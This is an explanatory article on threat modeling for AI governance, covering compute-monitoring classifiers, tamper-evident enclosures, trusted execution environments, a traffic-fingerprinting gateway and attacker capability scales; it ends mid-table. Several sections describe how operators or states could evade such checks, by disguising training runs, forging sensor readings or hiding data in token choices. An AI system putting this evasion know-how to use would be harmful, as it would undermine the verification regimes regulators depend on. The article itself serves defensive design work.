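# Threat Modeling for AI Governance Proposals: Adversary Statements, Attack Trees and Security Levels

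## What a threat model is and why governance proposals need one

A threat model is a written statement of what a system must protect, who might attack it, what the attacker can do, and what the designer assumes without proof. Engineers write threat models mostly for software. Threat models matter to AI governance because many proposed rules depend on a device or procedure that somebody may want to defeat, such as a meter on a chip or an inspection of a data center.

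How well a monitoring method works can depend heavily on whether someone is trying to defeat it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, to tell whether a chip is training an AI model. It classified 97.6% of cases correctly on cooperative machines, most of them in the cloud. When the researchers acted as an operator disguising training as other work, its accuracy fell to between 6% and 96%, depending on the disguise. Training the classifier on disguised examples improved its accuracy considerably.

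An advocate who quotes the first figure and a skeptic who quotes the bottom of the second range would both be right about the same program, because they have different operators in mind. Their argument can't get far until each describes the operator they assume.

### Adversary, attack surface, security goal

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defense of something, such as a piece of data, a computer or a whole environment. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, puts less emphasis on risk in its section *What is threat modeling?* and more on diagramming the system and looking for problems in the diagram. A threat model is the document this activity produces.

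An adversary is the party whose harmful actions the design must withstand. NIST's definition, which the certification body HITRUST reprints in its *Appendix C Glossary of Terms*, covers any "individual, group, organization, or government" that does harm or intends to. For an AI rule, that could be a company that would rather not report a training run, or a state that regrets signing a treaty. A threat model can name a treaty partner as the adversary without accusing it, because the model only describes what would happen if that partner cheated. This also helps honest parties, since passing a check that a cheater could pass doesn't show that they complied.

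NIST's entry *attack surface* defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The training classifier's attack surface includes the readings on the chip, the software that collects them, the channel that carries them to the regulator and the classifier program itself. The operator can also change the chip's workload without tampering with any of these.

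A security goal is a property that must hold whatever the adversary does, such as "if anyone trains a model on this chip, the regulator finds out." "The classifier is accurate" is not a security goal, because accuracy depends on what people choose to run.

Practitioners organize the work around four questions. Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modeling at Microsoft, explains them in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024):

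- *What are we working on?* People often change this to "What are we building?", and Shostack objects that "building" drags a team into analyzing the whole product, finished parts included. The distinction suits governance, where the mechanism usually sits on chips and in buildings that other people designed.
- *What can go wrong?* Shostack keeps the wording plain so that executives and engineers can both answer. For a governance mechanism the answers run from a forged reading to an inspector who takes a bribe.
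- *What are we going to do about it?* A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. It can also decide to do nothing and record why, and attacks that a designer openly declines to defend against are "out of scope".
- *Did we do a good job?* The Manifesto's version has "good enough", which Shostack finds useful for beginners but hard to judge over time.

No one can judge whether an AI rule is good enough until someone names the adversary. Shostack remarks that every threat model takes somebody's perspective and works better when that perspective is explicit. A regulator fears a hidden training run, while the company under inspection fears that the regulator's device will leak its designs, so one mechanism may need two threat models.

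### Where the practice came from

The oldest idea in the field, in its modern form, is that a cipher's security must depend only on its key, and everything else about it may be public. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, traces this idea to an 1883 article on military cryptography by Auguste Kerckhoffs. The second of Kerckhoffs' six requirements for a cipher system was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas adds that every secret in a security system is a place where it can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

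In the last round of their classifier experiment, Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the classifier's internals, and some of the resulting disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. They call this a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the program. A cryptographer following Kerckhoffs's principle would assume such access from the start. A treaty might also require it, since a state has little reason to accept a sealed device that it can't examine. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the designers of one proposed enforcement processor recommend open-source components so that the public can audit them, which only makes sense if the design stays secure when adversaries can read it.

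By the late 1990s, attention had moved from ciphers to whole systems and the people who attack them. Bruce Schneier complained in *Attack Trees* (1999) that the word "security" means nothing without answers to "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?". To answer these questions, he used attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the ways of reaching it. He insisted that a tree is useful only alongside knowledge of the attacker's skill, money, access and willingness to take risks.

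Earlier that year, Microsoft engineers Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) had written a memo for their colleagues, *The threats to our products*, that distinguished three terms people still mix up. A threat is any event that could harm the system, a vulnerability is the flaw that lets it happen, and an attack is an intruder's action to exploit that flaw. The memo then sorted threats into six types whose initials spell STRIDE. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the memo stayed inside Microsoft for more than a decade. The method still spread through the company, and Shostack recounts in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* how it became part of the development process for every product with significant security or privacy risks.

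The six types apply fairly easily to AI hardware. Suppose a chip counts the computation it performs and reports the total to a regulator.

| STRIDE type | In an ordinary software product | On a chip that reports its own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An intruder poses as a legitimate user | One chip reports under another chip's identity |
| Tampering | Someone changes stored or transmitted data | The operator alters the count |
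| Repudiability | A user denies an action and no record contradicts it | The operator denies a training run and no log shows it |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads data without permission | The reports expose the developer's trade secrets |
| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable | Reports stop and the operator blames a fault |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary user gains an administrator's powers | The operator gains powers meant for the manufacturer or regulator |

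Information disclosure differs from the other rows in that the operator is the likely victim and the regulator a possible culprit.

The memo's assumptions about who controls the system carry over less well to AI governance. Kohnfelder and Garg admit that when an administrator turns rogue "there is very little we can do to protect the system", and they note that software security usually takes physical protection for granted. They ask product teams to state whether they deal with such cases. This is reasonable for a business product, because the machine's owner is the customer the product serves. Under an AI rule, the owner is often the suspect, and he is also the administrator with physical access to the machine. A security feature that works well in a business product can therefore be weak at enforcing an AI rule.

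Standards bodies turned Schneier's question, "from whom?", into grades of attacker strength. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, bases part of its testing on how strong an attacker the product should resist.

### Why regulators look at chips

AI governance covers the norms, institutions and policies that steer how people develop and use AI. Much of the work on it concerns hardware, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share, but compute is physical. A large training run takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and anyone with the right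 access can count the chips and measure what they do. A handful of companies dominate the main steps of chip production. Sastry, Heim and colleagues also warn that compute controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power, and that some dangerous specialized models need too little compute for these controls to catch.

Some legal duties already depend on how much compute a developer uses. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations until the government rescinded it in January 2025. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues estimate that reaching the American threshold would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Ansari points out that authorities in the EU, the US and the UK depend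 on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them.

In this literature, an AI chip is a high-end data-center processor meant for AI work, and "GPU" and "accelerator" usually refer to the same thing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them need not affect makers of phones or cars. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip and controls its basic functions. A driver runs on the host computer and passes instructions to the chip. The person who runs the host can generally replace the driver, but firmware is harder to replace because a chip with secure boot will not load firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature.

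A hardware-enabled mechanism builds a governance function into AI chips or the equipment around them. O'Gara and colleagues stress that this doesn't always require new chips. Some versions could be firmware or driver updates that use features the chip already has, such as secure boot or a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor that can prove to an outsider which program it is running.

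Ansari sorts twenty hardware-level governance mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring means finding out what the chips are used for, as the training classifier does. Verification means confirming that a claim of compliance is true, for instance by inspecting a data center. Enforcement means constraining or punishing a violation, and ranges from closing a cloud customer's account to disabling a chip when its license runs out. Monitoring fails when a training run escapes notice, and verification fails when a false claim passes. Enforcement fails when the violator continues anyway, or when somebody uses the off-switch against a party that broke no rule.

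The prover is the party whose conduct is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. (Heim, Fist and colleagues call the prover the "attester".) One organization can hold both roles. A cloud company is a verifier when it checks what its customers run, and a prover when a regulator asks whether its own reports are honest.

### What goes wrong without one

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposed, among other approaches, a threat-based one that covered attacks on AI models and attacks carried out with them. The idea that attackers might also target the mechanism that enforces an AI rule took longer to get attention. Early workload classifiers, for example, learned from datasets such as the one behind *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), which contained 3,430 labeled jobs from a working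 research computer whose users had no obvious reason to hide anything. Heim, Fist and colleagues warned in 2024 that classification would get harder if customers disguised their work, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) included this difficulty in its list.

Ansari is harsher about the wider literature, saying that almost all of it comes from policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists who invoke on-chip meters and kill switches without asking whether anyone can build them, at what cost and against what threat model. That seems too sweeping for the technical papers of 2026, several of which describe their attackers with care. But Ansari is right to worry that people will count existing security features as half of a governance mechanism. The H100 already has secure boot and a trusted execution environment, but their designers wanted cloud customers to be able to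 share machines safely. Ansari cites a RAND report which found that these features don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack, and under many AI rules the prover has physical possession of the chip.

Writing down the adversary also reveals a design's trust assumptions, the conditions it relies on but does not check. Rahman and Tajdari consider two evaders. One is a tenant who rents time on someone else's chips and controls only his own programs, so the cloud company can trust its own readings. The other operates the hardware and controls all its software. The classifier works against him only if he can't alter the readings or feed the monitor false ones, which Rahman and Tajdari say software alone can't guarantee.

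Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, argue that no improvement to the classifier will help if the operator can forge the readings or replay old ones. They propose a probe that belongs to the verifier and clamps around the chip's power cables, outside the operator's software. The verifier then no longer has to trust the operator's readings, but needs physical access, probably a continuous presence on site, and confidence that nobody has interfered with the probe. Which set of assumptions is more acceptable depends on the prover. A domestic cloud company might tolerate a foreign-made probe and a resident inspector, but a rival military almost certainly wouldn't.

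A threat model for a governance mechanism goes through these steps:

1. State the guarantee: what the verifier must be able to conclude about the prover, and which assumptions the conclusion rests on.
2. Describe the adversary: people, money, time, skill, access, and willingness to be caught.
3. List the attacks open to that adversary and estimate what each would cost.
4. Choose the security level, meaning the strongest attacker the mechanism should withstand, and declare what is out of scope.
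5. Give the feasibility verdict, with the adversary's name in it.

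## Writing down the guarantee and the assumptions

"Limit large training runs" is a policy aim. Nobody could show that a mechanism had failed to achieve it, because the phrase doesn't specify which runs count, on whose chips, or over what period. A guarantee specifies a fact, the machines it concerns, a period, and how many missed violations and false alarms the parties will tolerate, so a tester can look for a counterexample.

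### From an aim to a guarantee that can fail

Nuclear inspectors already work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors must check a plant enough to conclude that nobody diverted that much over an accounting period. Planners can also set a target probability of detecting such a diversion within a given time. Because these figures are written down, a critic can calculate whether the agency inspects often enough.

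An AI rule in the same form might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> If an operator uses more than 10²⁶ operations within any twelve months to train one model on chips registered at its declared sites, the regulator will know within 30 days with at least 90% probability. An operator that obeys the rule will face at most two false alarms a year.

The phrase "train one model" is hard to define. Ansari lists several ways to gain capability without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring skills from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarging a model after its first training run, and spending more compute when the model answers questions. The drafters have to decide which of these count toward the total. Even a perfect count would only prove that the developer stayed within the limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying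 International Agreements on AI* that somebody still has to show separately that staying within the limit reduces the risk.

The phrase "chips registered at its declared sites" leaves a bigger gap. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs, confirming that declared uses of compute follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The second job includes finding both unreported work in known data centers and data centers that nobody reported. The illustrative guarantee doesn't cover unreported data centers, so a government could build one in secret and defeat the policy completely while the guarantee stayed true. Closing that gap takes other tools, such as chip registries or national intelligence, which have their own error rates.

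The period matters because a violator can spread a violation out. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion from protracted diversion, in which someone takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. A violator could similarly evade a compute limit that reset every month by splitting the work across months, so the example counts operations over any twelve months.

Error rates need a unit. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) monitored the current of a single chip and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on each chip at a 10,000-chip site would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. To meet the target of two a year across the site, each monitor could raise a false alarm only about once in 5,000 years. A verifier would do better to combine the readings and raise an alarm only when many chips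 look suspicious together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips.

That shortcut doesn't work for every guarantee. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Part II* of a study of hardware for AI rules that getting around a licensing restriction might mean modifying thousands or millions of chips, while stealing a model might take only one. A regulator counting training compute can therefore tolerate losing track of a few chips, but a company guarding its model has to protect every chip that holds it.

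### Detecting, preventing and deterring

Detection requires evidence that survives until the verifier looks at it. It can still work if the operator breaks the device, as long as he can't hide that he did. Petrie and Aarne propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG: a small processor that checks what an AI chip is doing, inside an enclosure that protects it from interference. For checking past conduct, they consider it sufficient that the enclosure is tamper-evident, meaning it shows afterwards that somebody interfered with it. This assumes that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed.

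Prevention requires more, because a verifier who finds a broken seal learns that a state has abandoned its promise, but the state still has working chips. For guarantees about future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore want a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before an intruder can get around the rules or extract secret keys. Only this kind of protection is any use against an overt adversary, who doesn't mind being seen. However, a false alarm from such an enclosure destroys a chip, while one from a seal only leads to an inspection.

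A detector can support prevention if its alarm comes early enough for someone to act. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, and it expects inspectors to notice sooner when that time is shorter. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The illustrative guarantee is weak by this standard because the regulator learns of the violation up to 30 days after the run passes the limit, by which time the developer may have finished the model and copied it. A regulator who wants to stop the run needs an alarm that triggers below the limit.

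Deterrence depends on what the prover expects to happen. In the simplest model, a prover who cheats gains *G* if he succeeds and loses *L* if the verifier catches him, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating has a positive expected value when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so the verifier needs *p* to exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). That threshold is 20% if the loss is four times the gain, and 80% if the loss is a quarter of the gain.

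So a fairly poor detector can deter, as long as the penalty is credible and the evidence is good enough to justify imposing it. Petrie and Aarne similarly judge flexHEG by whether getting around it would be a net loss for most actors. They count random inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers as part of its security, along with the enclosure. The argument is weaker when the potential gain is very large. A state that expects a model to bring decisive military advantage may see no penalty as comparable, and then the required *p* approaches 1.

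### Listing what the design takes on trust

You can find a design's trust assumptions by following the evidence from the chip to the verifier's conclusion and asking, at each step, who could have falsified it and whether anyone would notice. The design relies on trust wherever nobody would notice a falsification. Four assumptions come up in most hardware proposals.

The assumption of **honest manufacture** is that the device matches its published design and contains no hidden weakness. This is hard to assume under a treaty because, as Petrie and Aarne observe, the states under inspection may help design and build the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of methods for verifying chip design and fabrication, which concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.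 No one can patch a flaw in the silicon after installation.

One assumption is that nobody can forge or bypass the sensor. Even a probe outside the operator's software, like Gargiulo and Kulp's, needs someone to prevent the operator from tampering with it.

Many designs compare what a chip does with what the operator reported, so an incomplete or false report can make the comparison unreliable. Kimpson found that leaving a permitted activity out of the reference recordings set off constant alarms, which exposed the mistake, but an operator who secretly included training in the recordings could disable detection without setting off any alarm. Assumptions that can fail without warning, as in the second case, deserve the most attention.

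**Sound cryptography.** Signatures, encrypted reports and digital fingerprints are useless if the prover can forge them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, after AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Such a move is harder when the cryptography is built into a chip. Ansari notes that the owner has to replace the chip when the method becomes obsolete. A threat model should therefore name the methods a device uses and explain how to change them.

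### A worked example: fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a gateway device on every connection between an AI data center's computers and the outside world, to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. They are unusually explicit about what the device does and doesn't protect.

The device relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a piece of data, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data or find different data that produces the same hash. Traffic passes through in four steps:

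1. The device sits just behind the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic, so it handles readable data in both directions.
2. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the operator could use to hide a message. The random values it writes come from a "coin flip": each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can steer the result.
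3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise send a message through the timing.
4. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the verifier the hash and nothing else.

The prover keeps the full records. Later the verifier picks hashes and demands the data behind them. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and two customers' requests produced answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the prover sends both requests and both answers to a separate verification facility, which reruns the model and checks that the same 150 packets come out. The verifier learns whether the packets match without reading them.

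The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier, whose device could leak trade secrets, so an optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The verifier could also try to recover tokens from their hashes. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities, and the verifier could hash them all in advance and look for matches. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per message, or a hash that covers many packets.

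The verifier can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.1% and *k* is 3,200, the chance is 96%, however much traffic the cluster sends.

The fraction worth catching, however, depends on the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would send up to 1,260 petabytes a year, so a one-terabyte model would be less than a millionth of the total. By the same formula, a 96% chance of catching a leak that small would take about four million checks, each of which means rerunning some of the work. The traffic estimate is a deliberate upper bound, and a cluster that sent a tenth as much would need a tenth as many checks. In either case, the number of checks should be based on the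 smallest leak that matters, much as nuclear inspection starts from the significant quantity.

The design rests on some large assumptions. Above all, the gateway must be the only way out, which requires somebody to monitor the building. Cankaya and colleagues mention radio emissions, power lines and heat as other possible channels and leave them to others. They also leave out:

- the rerunning of challenged work, and the judgment of whether declared work is legal
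- hidden data centers
- messages concealed in the requests that customers send in
- data that nobody can check, such as temperature readings, which they would limit by rules
- traffic between chips inside the cluster

An out-of-scope declaration is most useful when it identifies who must deal with the excluded attack, as several of these do. The worrying exclusion is building security, because the whole guarantee depends on it and the operator controls the building.

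This guarantee also falls short of the one a treaty would want, because an operator could train a forbidden model inside the cluster and send nothing out. Cankaya and colleagues reply that if enough challenged records check out, the cluster would have had no time or capacity left for hidden work. That follows only if the verifier knows how much computing the cluster can do and how busy it was. They accept that learning this takes additional checks, such as taps on the internal network.

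Nobody has yet built the device or tested it against an attacker. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, but their example cluster would send around 320 gigabits per second, some 8,000 times more. They say that existing equipment already scrubs traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months. Storage looks affordable, since the hard drives for a year of the operator's records would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data center.

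They estimate that faked hardware failures could leak about one kilobit a day, a rate at which a one-terabyte model would take millions of years to send out. But AI models generate text partly at random, and reruns don't reproduce it exactly, so an operator can hide data in the choice of words. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips whose operator controls every answer, the estimate is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out the same model in under three days. The guarantee therefore fails against that operator for now. Making the model's computations exactly repeatable would fix this, because the verifier could then reject any deviation. Some AI developers have already managed this under fixed conditions.

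### Trusted execution environments

Designers sometimes adopt a component without noticing that they are also adopting its maker's assumptions. The main example in AI governance is the trusted execution environment, which uses a signed report, called an attestation, to prove what a chip is running. Attestations are attractive to a regulator, who could learn, without seeing the model, that a developer ran a required safety test.

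*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six things that users of current products such as Intel's SGX must trust. Trusting them has different implications when the user is a regulator and the inspected party owns the machine.

| What the user must trust | A cloud customer's position | A regulator's position |
|---|---|---|
| The design is as secure as the maker claims | Relies on the maker's reputation | Relies on a maker that may be foreign or under a rival's influence |
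| The factory built the chip to that design | The same | The same |
| Nobody learned the chip's secret key during manufacture | The same | The same |
| Nobody with the chip in hand can extract the key cheaply | The cloud company guards the chip | The operator has the chip and may want the key |
| The chip's computations don't leak secrets, for instance through power use | The cloud company has little reason to measure them | The operator can take measurements at leisure |
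| Nobody can forge an attestation | Holds if the rest hold | Fails if the operator gets the key |

Bellemare reports that commercial trusted execution environments exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, so the H100 is not unusual in lacking protection against them. The exclusion is sensible for a cloud customer, whose provider guards its buildings and wants to keep its customers. In governance, however, the excluded attacker is the prover itself, so the components may work exactly as their makers promised and still give the regulator nothing to rely on.

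These products have had trouble even within narrower limits. Ansari cites a series of attacks on SGX, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, as evidence that such protection is hard to make robust. Bellemare adds that some smartphone versions aim to resist certain hardware attacks, and that researchers have attacked those too. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access.

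Blockchain projects have run into the same problem, because strangers with money at stake operate their machines. Some projects respond by accepting only machines in the data centers of a known cloud company, which then acts as guardian. A domestic regulator could do the same when it is inspecting a customer of the cloud company. This fails when the cloud company itself is the prover, or when its government is the treaty partner under suspicion.

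Governance designers can also add protection around the chip, as FlexHEG's enclosure would, but this adds assumptions about the enclosure and the people who inspect it. The traffic gateway instead avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust, because each side can watch the other's components through optical splitters.

Bellemare would rather redesign the chip so that users need not trust either the operator or the manufacturer. The proposal combines open designs, microscope checks that a finished chip matches its design, and keys derived from tiny random differences between chips, which a manufacturer can neither predict nor copy. Bellemare expects this research program to take considerable time. Until then, Bellemare wants researchers to work out exactly what each physical attack costs so that designers can account for it.

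## Describing the adversary

A detection rate that deters a company may not deter a state. A threat model therefore needs a capability statement, which describes how many people the attacker has, how much it can spend, what it can access, and how much it wants to avoid discovery.

### The owner as attacker

RAND (2024) studied how AI companies can stop thieves from copying their models' weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, so it treats the owner of the machines as the defender. Under many AI rules, the owner is the suspect, and the company's locks and guards keep the inspector out.

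An adversary that owns the hardware doesn't have to break in and can work on it without interruption. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a cheating state could also build replicas of the verification equipment, test attacks on them in secret, and use only the reliable ones on the real system. An owner can also hide a few false faults among many genuine ones. Petrie and Aarne recount that Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model stopped 466 times in 54 days, and that Meta traced 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware.

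But owners also have weaknesses that burglars don't. The verifier knows an owner's name and address, can come back next month, and can talk to the owner's employees.

Some owners have help from their government. Cankaya's design, meant for an agreement between rival states, assumes the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies. It also assumes that the verifier is an equally strong coalition that wants to steal the prover's secrets, so the design needs a capability statement for each side. In the comments on the forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya leaves undeclared data centers out of scope, considering them more a political problem than a technical one.

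### What to put in the statement

A secret project needs people, and every participant might talk. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of tipping off the verifier, independently of the others. The secret then survives a year with probability 0.99ⁿ for *n* participants, which is 61% for 50 people and less than 1% for 500. A state that vets its staff and punishes leaks might cut the individual chance to 0.1%, and then 500 people would be about as likely to keep the secret as 50 were at 1%.

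Petrie and Aarne make a similar distinction without the arithmetic. They expect a company to confide in a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, while a state might use hundreds of specialists because it routinely runs secret operations. They compare the company case to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. They call it one of the larger known examples of this kind of deception, but it's weak evidence for an upper limit on the number of people involved, because larger conspiracies may have stayed secret.

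Inside help is a separate field because the adversary's most useful accomplice may work for the defending side. An inspector, a chip designer or a clerk at the body that authorizes devices could each help the adversary more than ten additional engineers. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes bribery, extortion and getting a confederate hired. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many of these methods but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

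An attacker's money, time and skill seem easier to describe, but cost estimates can mislead. Analysts often estimate an attack's difficulty from its development cost, such as $500,000 for a way into a popular web browser. RAND objects that a state that already maintains such tools pays far less to use one again. An adversary statement should therefore include what the attacker already has as well as what it would spend.

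It is also risky to infer an attacker's limits from what companies do today. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that a company may choose one training method over another only to save some money, and a state with a strategic motive could use the more expensive one. They assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

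An adversary's physical access to a chip can range from renting it over the internet to having it in a laboratory equipped to take it apart. Petrie and Aarne note that AI developers may be in either position, since some manage their own data centers and others rent.

An adversary's influence over design or manufacture matters most under a treaty. Petrie and Aarne worry that an inspected state could steer the design of the protective enclosure toward a weakness only it knows how to exploit. Such a weakness is hard to find afterwards. Cankaya mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. Because they added no components and left the layout alone, even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

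The number of chips an attacker must defeat depends on what the proposal guarantees. For example, a rule might forbid spending more than 10²⁶ operations on one model within twelve months. Breaking it would take about 15,000 H100 chips running for the full year, based on Heim, Fist and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 chips for 90 days. An attacker with a billion dollars could then spend about $67,000 per chip, which is a lot. A firmware flaw, however, costs the same to find whether the attacker uses it on one chip or all of them.

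The last field is tolerance of discovery. A covert adversary cheats only if the chance of detection is low enough, while an overt adversary doesn't care about being detected.

Here is a complete statement for a chip that counts its own computation, with illustrative numbers:

> As of December 2026, the operator is a company that owns its data center and 20,000 chips. Up to 30 employees know of the plan. They have $10 million, one year, professional software skills and an ordinary electronics laboratory. Nobody at the chip maker or the inspectorate helps them, and they had no say in the chip's design. They must falsify the count on 15,000 chips, and they will drop any method that inspectors have more than a 5% chance of detecting.

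A critic can dispute any clause of this adversary statement. They might argue that the company could recruit a former employee of the chip maker, or that it would accept a 20% risk. The phrase "a sophisticated adversary" is too vague to correct in this way.

### Four published scales

Writing such a statement for every mechanism is laborious and makes designs hard to compare, so several groups have published ready-made grades. RAND's are the most detailed. Its researchers consulted information-security specialists from government, industry and AI companies, and defined five grades of "operational capacity" (OC):

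| Grade | Typical example | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | A top-priority operation by a leading state agency | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

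The grades describe operations, so one agency can run OC4 operations routinely and an OC5 operation occasionally. OC5 operations are rare because they are so large. The budget for one is more than a quarter of the roughly $3.7 billion that the US Department of Defense allocated to cyber operations in 2020.

The experts agreed much more about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. Public evidence doesn't resolve the disagreement, because many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The evidence is thinnest for OC4 and OC5, the levels treaty designers need.

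The scale also describes chip owners poorly. Each grade includes all the abilities of the grades below it, so the scale reduces an attacker's strength to a single number. A small AI company with five conspirators and a modest budget would rank around OC2 or OC3, yet it has its own chips in its own building, access that an OC2 burglar would lack. Scher and Thiergart therefore add access to the description, asking readers to imagine an OC5 attacker with physical access to the chips. They want a mechanism to make violations harder by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

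*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would enforce export controls through mechanisms built into the chips. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts to help choose hardware. For example, CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, while stronger protection would make visits less necessary. It recommends introducing on-chip mechanisms in easy settings and moving to harder ones as testing allows. The proposal doesn't give attacker headcounts or budgets for each context. CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to work out specific attackers for each export market, with help from the intelligence agencies.

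Petrie and Aarne start from what the device is for. They describe four scenarios for flexHEG, their proposed processor and protective enclosure for AI chips:

- In *domestic oversight*, the adversary is a developer that wants to avoid detection. If inspectors check chips at random, it can tamper physically with only as many as it could plausibly report lost.
- In *treaty verification*, the adversary is a state, and again a covert one. A state that broke the treaty openly would leave nothing to verify.
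- In *treaty enforcement*, the device must keep working after the state has stopped pretending. The state can then put thousands of experts on the problem and, if they find a flaw, apply it to its whole stock of chips.
- In *defensive protection*, the owner is on the defender's side. The adversary is an outside thief or a rogue employee, who may need only one device.

The enforcement scenario has a second, easily overlooked adversary: a state that helps to design the device might hide a means of sabotage in it and use it on other countries' chips. Petrie and Aarne compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. The sabotage could be a sudden shutdown, or occasional errors that slow development without the victims knowing why.

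Ansari sorts attackers by their tools and criticizes the governance literature for often treating "tamper-proof" as a property a chip either has or lacks. Commercial actors mostly attack the logic of a mechanism, for example by restructuring their work to fool a classifier or exploiting a mistake in how the chip checks its license. Well-funded groups outside government, in places with lax laws, can also make selective physical attacks with equipment anyone can buy. States have specialized laboratories that can reverse-engineer a chip and edit its circuits.

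Ansari's middle tier exposes a weakness in James Petrie's proposal to scatter thousands of tiny off-switches across a chip, each built from about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that a block so small has room for defenses against attackers who read its secrets from its power use or disrupt it with voltage changes. Experience with smartcards suggests that those defenses take up a lot of space.

The schemes line up roughly as follows, though the matches are approximate.

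| Attacker | RAND | CNAS | Petrie and Aarne | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
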